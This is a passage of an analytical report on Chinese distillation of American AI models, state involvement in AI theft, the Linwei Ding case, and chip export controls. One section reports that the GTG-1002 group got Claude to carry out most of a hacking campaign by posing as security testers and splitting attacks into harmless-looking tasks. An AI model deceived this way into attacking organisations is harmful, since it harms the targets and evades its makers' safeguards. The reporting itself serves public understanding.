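The period the agencies give still cannot be right. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody outside their makers could have been collecting their answers by the middle of the year. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's campaign continued into late 2025 and someone wrote down the wrong end date. Elsewhere the agencies say the campaign has run "since at least late 2024" and give no end date.

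The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally be allowed. The drafters may have copied model names from raw records without sorting them. If so, the lists could be decent evidence of which models the companies used, but poor evidence of when they used them or whether each use broke any terms.

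None of this clears DeepSeek or Moonshot. A wrong date in a long document is minor, and the agencies may have been more careful about the state than about release dates. But readers can catch a wrong release date by using public records, and they have no way to check the claim about Beijing.

### What Chinese policy encourages

Reuters searched more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of the state's role. The Straits Times carried its findings in November 2026 under the title *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters concluded that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

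The main national example is a policy package on AI in manufacturing that eight Chinese government agencies published in January 2026. It includes guidance supporting training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also encouraged techniques that reduce the computing power a model needs. The stated purpose is to spread small, cheap models through Chinese industry.

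That purpose does not require an American model. A factory that wants a small model to spot faulty welds, for example, can distil one from a larger model in Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights Alibaba publishes, and follow the policy without sending any prompts to the United States. The policy is therefore evidence that officials encourage distillation in general, but much weaker evidence that they encourage *unauthorised* distillation, although a company that wanted to distil Claude could probably take some reassurance from it.

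The academic papers are better evidence of whether Beijing knows, because Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models' outputs. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. An official who read these papers would have known that Chinese developers learn from American models, and industry ministries usually employ people to follow such research.

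That official would not have learned from these papers how the large campaigns got their access. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, about 3,000 times the number of o1 answers in the Shanghai project, and American officials called the fraudulent accounts behind those exchanges covert. The open literature makes it very probable that Chinese officials know researchers use GPT-4o to make training data, but it offers little evidence of whether they know when a company has bought thousands of fake accounts.

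The distilling done at Shanghai Jiao Tong, a public university, involved a state body only in a loose sense, and it would be a stretch to count it as taking by state agencies. University researchers in many countries choose their own methods, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that a ministry chose this one.

### Chengdu, and what happened afterwards

By the summer of 2026, at least some Chinese regulators knew of the accusations. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned them that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to such theft, but made no concrete commitment.

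The account of the Chinese reply comes from one side of the negotiation, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters. If the account is accurate, it fits quite well with the view that Beijing tolerates distillation. The officials did not deny that it happens, and they left themselves room to act later. But they could have given the same answer if they saw nothing wrong with it, or if they were stalling for colleagues who had ordered it. Diplomats also rarely concede a point at the meeting where the other side first presses it.

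Chinese developers seem to have been uncertain as well. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had in recent months asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of output for training begins. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The report rests on one anonymous source. If it is true, the developers' question is evidence that the industry ministry, at least, was not directing the work, since companies carrying out a ministry's orders would have little reason to ask it whether the work was allowed. The intelligence services could still have made a secret request that other officials knew nothing about. By asking, the Chinese developers also informed the ministry of organised collection, so it could much less plausibly claim ignorance from then on. The ministry's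 answer would be more informative still, since permission would amount to encouragement and silence would look like tolerance.

Reports from the autumn suggest that the practice continued. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. In July, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had said it was still too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were distilled from OpenAI's. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest releases. Astra only became available to customers in September, so if the report is right, this distillation took place after the Chengdu talks. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes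 that the claims about Astra rest largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support them.

This sequence is probably the best available evidence for the middle view. American officials complained to the Chinese regulators, and companies that those regulators can discipline apparently kept distilling. However, a few months is a short time for a government to settle its position on a disputed technique, especially one that its own industrial policy promotes. Continued distillation through the following year would be much stronger evidence.

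The agencies claim that Beijing was probably aware of campaigns that began in late 2024, but the clearest evidence that regulators knew comes from July 2026. Washington's complaints may have created some of the awareness that it now cites against Beijing. OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, so Chinese officials could easily have heard the allegation long before Chengdu, but they would not have known from that alone that it was true.

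### Why tolerance might suit Beijing

No public document records a Chinese decision to tolerate unauthorised distillation, so the reasons for such a decision can only be inferred, though they are fairly strong.

The chip shortage gives companies their own reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. If companies are already doing something useful at their own expense, a ministry gains little by ordering them to do it. Ordering them might even do harm, because companies are better placed than officials to judge which capabilities they lack. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new model within a day, and a ministry that had to approve each target would struggle to act as quickly.

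Tolerating distillation is also less risky for Beijing diplomatically than ordering it. If American intelligence could show that a ministry had directed the extraction of Claude's abilities, Washington could hold the Chinese state responsible and would be under pressure to punish it as well as the companies. As long as the companies act for themselves, Chinese officials can defend distillation in general, promise to investigate any theft, and blame a company if the evidence becomes embarrassing. They can also offer to stop distillation in exchange for concessions. Washington announced on 16 November that it would tighten China's access to advanced chips, and distillation partly makes up for that shortage, so Beijing would lose by ending it without getting anything in return.

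Beijing may also have mixed feelings about distillation. Xi wants China to control its own AI technology, and distillation ties Chinese developers to models that American companies can alter or withdraw. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. An official who shared this worry might tolerate distillation as a stopgap but be reluctant to make it national policy. This is perhaps the most persuasive reason to expect Beijing to tolerate the taking rather than organise it, because it explains why a government that cares so much about AI might hold back.

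### Where the view is weak

To an outsider, a policy of tolerance would look much the same as a well-hidden policy of direction. In both cases companies distil, officials defend the technique, and there is no published order to take anything from an American model. The middle view fits the public evidence partly because it predicts so little. Someone who already believed that Beijing directs the companies would find little reason to reconsider in Reuters' account, except perhaps the developers' request for guidance.

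China's record gives that person some support, since the details of Yanjun Xu's campaign emerged only through an American prosecution. Beijing has also been more than a bystander. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has policies to spread AI through industry, developers have apparently asked it about the limits of collection, and national policy recommends distillation as a technique. If ministry officials understood that much of China's distillation relied on the outputs of American models, "general encouragement" would describe their conduct better than "tolerance".

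The view may also overstate the state's control and intent. Beijing can tolerate only what it is able to stop, and while it could surely discipline six large companies, the thousands of small resellers would be harder to control, as its unenforced rules against them suggest. The practice could also continue for years without anyone in authority deciding to allow it. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the commerce ministry have different jobs, and each might regard foreign companies' terms of use as another agency's responsibility.

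Chinese officials may also see little to forbid. Distillation is legal in general, and Chinese industrial policy recommends it. The clearest wrong in most of the American accusations is a breach of contract with companies that don't offer their services in China. A regulator with this view would know that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could stop them, but would see no more reason to intervene than with most business practices. This meets the definition of tolerance but is much less sinister than the word suggests, and it is close to the Chinese government's own position that distillation is a normal part of developing AI.

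## The view that this is ordinary practice and mostly China's own progress

The Chinese government and some independent analysts describe distillation as common in the industry and credit much of China's progress to its own engineers. But Beijing rejects the American accusations outright, while the analysts accept that Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission and doubt that this explains how good Chinese models have become.

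### Beijing's answer to the September advisory

China's foreign ministry replied to the three American agencies within a day, urging the United States on 9 September 2026 to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao Ning, a spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". That overstates China's self-reliance, at least in hardware. Uren (2026) reports in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's.

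The commerce ministry gave a longer answer the same day, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said it helps developing countries benefit from AI. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies and an American monopoly on computing power. The ministry offered to discuss AI with the United States, as the two presidents had agreed, but promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

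The ministry has a point about the lack of evidence against the Chinese state, since the agencies published none for their claim that Beijing was probably aware. Its objection is weaker against the claims about companies, because Anthropic had published counts for each developer and described how it identified them. The ministry did not discuss the counts or the method.

The ministry also did not mention fraudulent accounts, resellers, or premium subscriptions, which are central to the American complaint. According to the agencies, Chinese companies bought the subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The ministry insisted that distillation is a neutral technique, but this mostly answered a charge that Washington had not made. Even *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Communist Party-owned Global Times,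 acknowledged that the agencies regard distillation as legitimate in AI research.

The ministry came closest to addressing false accounts when it complained that some American companies put broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements. In the Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), it calls these "overlord clauses", an everyday Chinese expression for terms that a powerful seller forces on its customers. A programmer in Shanghai who just wants help with his code, but can get it only through a reseller, might reasonably agree that the restrictions are unfair.

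The complaint is much less persuasive coming from a company that trains its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict customers in other countries from using outputs to build competing models, so a Chinese developer would have needed permission even without the geographical limits.

The commerce ministry also did not deny that the government knew, but this is weak evidence, because a government that considers the practice normal has little reason to say whether it knew. It is more surprising that the ministry did not repeat what regulators had reportedly said in Chengdu about acting against intellectual-property theft. A public offer to investigate the false accounts would have carried little risk for Beijing if it believed the companies had done nothing wrong, but it would have looked like a concession shortly before Xi was due to meet Trump.

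### Have American companies done the same?

The commerce ministry's most specific argument is that Washington applies a double standard. It said American companies' own reports on their models reveal that they "extensively distill Chinese models", but it named no company or report. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), makes the claim sound bigger by referring to "a large number of Chinese models". The Chinese text says the companies distil heavily, but not how many models they distil. The ministry had already made the accusation in late July, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*, a Romanian report that also gives no names.

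American companies have also distilled or modified Chinese models. In July 2025 Nvidia released the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models. Nvidia started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained them on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1-0528. This is distillation, and Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the United States, described it openly. Earlier that year the American search company Perplexity took the weights of R1, trained the model to answer questions that Chinese censorship suppresses, and released the result as R1 1776.

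Both companies had permission. DeepSeek publishes R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, and the release announcement explicitly allowed others to distil it. Anyone can download the weights, so neither company needed a false account to get them.

Cursor, an American maker of coding software, is a less clear-cut example. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was based on. After a user found Kimi's name in a model identifier, Cursor acknowledged that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot then said that the use was authorised, through an American company that hosts the model. Cursor was slow to credit Moonshot, but it did not break into any system to get the model.

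Beijing also cites a letter in which nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The letter is good evidence that American companies depend on these models, but it is little help in judging whether Chinese developers took anything without permission.

The ministry is therefore right that American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models, but the comparison fails because the two cases differ in how companies get access. The ministry has not identified an American company that disguised itself to collect a Chinese model's answers. American companies have little need for disguise, because Chinese developers give away what American developers sell under conditions. Even if the Chinese policy is more generous, and perhaps better for the world, it doesn't follow that a buyer may ignore the American conditions.

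Beijing would have a stronger case if it pointed to the text that American developers scraped from the internet, because those developers can't defend the scraping by citing an open licence.

People in the American industry have also called the practice normal. When suspicion first fell on DeepSeek in January 2025, Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, said that learning from rivals was "par for the course". He compared it to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines. However, Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, which carried his remarks, notes that Databricks does not distil a model when the terms of service prohibit it. Rao may well have been right about how competitors behave, but his company's policy suggests that the terms still matter.

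### What the accused companies have said

The companies have said much less than the ministries. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the September advisory. Companies often decline to comment on the day of an accusation, so the lack of a response means little by itself.

DeepSeek gave its most useful answer a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages containing text that other AI systems wrote. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be certain that R1 had not copied OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work made it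 plausible that DeepSeek's method did not need them. This answer is better evidence than a press statement because technical experts could ask DeepSeek for details. But it concerned only R1, not the accounts that Anthropic later traced to DeepSeek's researchers.

Moonshot has defended its Kimi K3 model in more detail. K3 came out in mid-July 2026, and rumours that Moonshot had distilled it from Claude spread almost at once. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that it was not a distilled copy of an existing model (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型*). Few technical critics would claim that K3 is a copy, and Huang's denial could be true even if Moonshot had used millions of Claude's answers in part of the training.

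He also spoke a day before Kratsios made his more detailed accusation about Anthropic's Fable model. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal distillation platform that switched rapidly between methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Hamit's report came out the next day.

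Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote on X that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his post alongside criticism from AI experts who called the American claims "political" and "reckless".

Xian's argument is fairly strong against the idea that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because developers spend months giving a large model its basic skills and two weeks is far too short. It is weaker against a smaller role for Fable, because developers can add distilled examples near the end of training. The argument also assumes that nobody at Moonshot could use Fable before its public release. It doesn't apply to earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling.

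Some independent evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. That is better evidence than the single screenshot then going round social media, though K3 might have picked up the name from the large amount of Claude's text on the web. Greenblatt's result makes it more likely that Claude's outputs were in K3's training data, but it can't show how Moonshot got them or how much they helped.

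### Analysts who accept that distillation happens

Helen Toner is perhaps the clearest example of the second group. In her April 2026 testimony to the Senate, she said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, but that public information does not show how much this has helped them. She took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that the companies gain at least something, but thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary reason they can follow American developers so closely.

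She based her argument partly on the limits of distillation, which can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but not the rest. She called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft. Measures aimed only at distillation could also hurt American companies' products, or draw effort away from detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks.

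Toner said that several other factors, "both legitimate and illegitimate", matter at least as much as distillation, and she described hacking and insider theft as serious threats. Her view is therefore compatible with a large amount of Chinese theft. She also left open whether the companies coordinate with one another or get help from the government, and wanted American investigators to find out.

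American officials put more weight on distillation than she does. One told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the same investigation, also published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed. They said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave figures. Their claims don't settle much, because the official had a policy to defend and people close to the developers may want to protect their reputation.

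Dean Ball's view carries more weight because it goes against the interests of his employer, OpenAI, which is one of the accusers. Ball leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures and criticized K3 when it came out, arguing that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier research. Yet according to Li, he acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

### Chinese techniques that others have adopted

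Published research is the best evidence for the claim that Chinese engineers are innovative, because other developers can test a technique and decide whether to use it. In February 2024 DeepSeek described a training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a scoring system rates each one. Training pushes the model towards the answers that did better than the group's average. GRPO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need the second large model that earlier methods usually used to estimate how good an answer ought to be. Nvidia used it to train its largest Llama-Nemotron model in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for Tülu 3.1.

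DeepSeek published another technique, multi-head latent attention, in May 2024. While a language model writes, it stores data about the text so far, which takes up scarce memory on the chip. The technique compresses this data, and DeepSeek reported that it took up 93 per cent less memory than in its previous model. The French developer Mistral used the same design in its Mistral Large 3 model in December 2025. A company short of good chips has an obvious reason to work on problems like this, and solving them doesn't require access to Claude.

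Moonshot's latest claims are harder to judge. Huang credited K3's performance to three techniques:

- an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, which he said gets the results of 40 trillion tokens of data from 20 trillion;
- a form of attention whose training cost rises only in proportion to the length of the text;
- a new way of passing information between the model's layers, which he said makes K3 25 per cent more efficient to run.

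These are the company's own figures. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports Huang as saying that Moonshot's core techniques and papers are public, which makes checking easier than it is with most American developers. The optimiser is partly American in origin. Press reports call it "Moon Clip", which is almost certainly MuonClip, Moonshot's extension of Muon, a method that the American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues introduced in 2024. Moonshot's contribution was to keep the method stable in very large models. That is real engineering, but "self-reliance" is a poor description of work that builds on an American method.

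K3 also came first in Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking of models' ability to build web interfaces, ahead of every closed American model on the list. This counts against the claim Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made in September that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us". But one ranking of one skill is weak evidence of a general lead, and DeepSeek itself estimated in its V4 report that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. One would expect a lag of a few months from a company that relied on distillation, but also from one with good engineers and too few chips.

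Innovation and distillation can also support each other. GRPO needs something to score the model's answers, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, among other tasks. A developer with a better training method may get more out of a rival's model. So the techniques are strong evidence that Chinese developers can do original work, but they don't show how much that work contributed to a particular model's quality.

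These arguments are even weaker evidence about the state's role. If distillation brings only a modest gain, Beijing has less reason to organise it, and the companies' commercial motives become a more plausible explanation. But intelligence services often collect things of modest value when doing so takes little effort. Home-grown progress also doesn't imply that the government was uninvolved, because a state can subsidise original research while tolerating unauthorised distillation.

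## What the known cases show about the state's part

Motives and national policies are consistent with all three views. Individual cases are a more direct test, because investigators have sometimes obtained a suspect's messages, business plans and travel records. Few of these cases have reached a court, and the best-documented one changed a good deal in August 2026.

### What Linwei Ding took, and for whom

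Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its largest models. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, then converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to prosecutors' figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

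More than two thousand of those pages contained AI trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's own AI chips, its graphics processor systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights among them.

Ding was secretly involved with two Chinese companies while he worked at Google. By June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of the start-up Rongshu, and he spent that winter in China helping it raise money. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large AI models. In a Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he wrote of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors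 said he had an intern use his Google pass to make it seem he was at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

His dealings with the Chinese state came later. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of many schemes that reward people for bringing technical skills to China. He wrote in his application that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

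In each of these episodes, Ding was trying to interest the state in his company. The Justice Department's account of the trial mentions no intelligence officer and no official who asked him for Google's files, so it does not support Mahmood's claim that Ding worked with Chinese intelligence. The timing also suggests a private venture, because he started copying the files a month before the first emails prosecutors cited about the Rongshu job and more than a year before he applied to Shanghai.

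### What the Economic Espionage Act requires

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on 14 counts, two for each of seven categories of secrets. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act, which covers taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner and carries up to ten years in prison per count. The other seven were for economic espionage under section 1831, which carries up to 15 years per count. Those counts required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

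Before the trial, Ding argued that he could not be convicted of espionage because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in April 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that section 1831 does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, or the thief to have handed over the secrets. The benefit to the government can be economic, strategic or reputational.

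Section 1831 therefore concerns the thief's intent, and it can mislead in both directions about what the state did. An engineer who copies chip designs hoping to sell them to a ministry can be guilty even if the ministry has never heard of him. An engineer whom an intelligence service steers through a front company may be innocent of espionage if he believes the company is private. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, overlooked this when it wrote of the January verdict, in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), that Ding stole "on behalf of the Chinese government". The jury did not have to find that, and the espionage half of its verdict has since been set aside.

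### Why the espionage counts fell

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts, The Standard reports in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets when he uploaded them, between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he could hardly infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn, according to Courthouse News.

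The prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after the contacts with the state had begun. Chhabria replied that the prosecutors had never argued at trial that the download was itself a theft.

The acquittal is therefore narrower than some headlines suggested. Prosecutors failed to prove what Ding intended at the time of the uploads. They did not need to prove that he "was working for China", though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* opens by explaining that they never did. If prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft, the espionage counts might have survived, but the public would know no more about what any Chinese official had done.

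Chhabria seems to have long doubted the espionage theory, and not only because of the dates. In 2025 he found it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state "as opposed to benefiting himself". Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not sound like an intelligence operation. But when Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison on 1 September, he called the same conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless one referred to the copying and the other to the attempts to profit from it.

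The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter between states. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, covering five Chinese entities. But *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the theft as apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms. The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so they add little to what the trial showed. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

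Of the seven levels, the Ding case fits general encouragement, but only weakly. National policy and the Shanghai scheme gave engineers like Ding reason to expect that China would reward them for building AI infrastructure. There is no public evidence that any official knew he had taken Google's designs. The case would rank much higher if an official had messaged him during the months of copying, or if a body that knew where the designs came from had given him a grant. If it emerged that Shanghai had rejected him and the two state entities had never replied, the case would look more like an ordinary theft by a man who hoped for government customers.

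### The intrusions at OpenAI and Mercor

No Chinese link to the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is publicly known, though people often mention it when they warn about Chinese spying. The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

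Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the intrusion that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about what the Chinese government might do, so his message is not strong evidence that it was responsible for this intrusion. The warning may still have been right, and it helps explain why people associate the intrusion with China. The executives' belief is not strong evidence either, since they had reason to play down the incident and chose not to ask the FBI to investigate. There is too little information to place the case on the scale without a technical link to a known Chinese group or evidence that the stolen details reached a Chinese developer.

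The 2026 breach at the data supplier Mercor looks like ordinary crime. Mercor linked it to a tampered version of LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Security researchers attributed the tampering to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. No public evidence connects either group to the Chinese state. The tampered program reached many companies besides Mercor, so the hackers were probably not looking for AI training data in particular.

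Even so, criminals who steal four terabytes of data usually want to sell it, and a Chinese laboratory could buy it. The laboratory would then have gained from a theft that nobody in China had ordered. The state would be involved only if one of its agencies had paid for the data or commissioned the break-in.

### GTG-1002, which used Claude for spying

Among these cases, the clearest attribution to the Chinese state concerns the misuse of an AI model rather than the theft of one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

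The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. They broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check its attribution.

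If Anthropic is right, the spying belongs at one of the two highest levels. It counts as taking if state agencies did it themselves, or as direction if the group was a contractor like i-Soon, a firm whose leaked files showed it hacking for Chinese government clients. Anthropic did not report that the group took weights, algorithms or training data from an AI developer, and using Claude to break into a bank does not give the hackers the model itself. So the case shows that the state has capable hackers who target technology companies and can get access to American models. It would be evidence of state theft of AI if one of the thirty targets turned out to be an AI laboratory whose research the group had copied.

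People sometimes mention GTG-1002 alongside the distillation campaigns because Anthropic found both, and in each case Chinese users hid their identity. Nobody has published evidence that the hackers and the distillers shared accounts, staff or orders.

### Megaspeed and the chips in South-East Asia

Chip diversion involves the largest sums of any of these cases. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, buys Nvidia chips, builds data centres in South-East Asia and rents computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. American officials have been investigating it since late 2024 on suspicion that some of its chips are also entering China illegally. Rediff's *Nvidia CEO's female friend was Chinese asset* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, says that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment containing Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024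 and February 2026.

That sum is for purchases, and most of the equipment may have stayed in Malaysia. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* cites a larger figure from The Information for deliveries to China, reporting that companies tied to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped move at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips there. Nvidia says it looked into the claims of smuggling by Megaspeed and found them false. No court has ruled on them.

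Lawful and unlawful business are easy to confuse in this case. American export controls already covered shipments of advanced chips to China and to companies with headquarters there, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Alibaba was probably using this gap when it rented computing power from Megaspeed in Malaysia, although moving the same servers to Shanghai without a licence would have been an offence.

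The distinction also matters for Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia hardware in Thailand. If Moonshot only rented the machines, it may well have broken no rule then in force. If it owned them, the controls would have applied even in Thailand, because they depended on where the buyer was headquartered. In either case, Kratsios accused a company and, as reported, did not allege that a Chinese ministry or local government paid for the servers or arranged the deal.

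Other chip cases also centre on traders and employees. The Next Web reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation. These are accusations. Smugglers can resell scarce chips at a high price, so they hardly need a government to motivate them.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

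The US Commerce Department closed much of the rental gap in November with a new rule. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a Chinese company access to chips with a combined "total processing performance" of more than 12 million. TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

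The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a middleman. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit will need permission to use even its existing chips for them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre refuses to tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

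These limits on renting chips do not stop anyone from sending prompts to Claude, so they have little direct effect on distillation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule also removed an earlier export control on model weights. But the US government had never enforced that control, and stealing weights remains a crime under the Economic Espionage Act.

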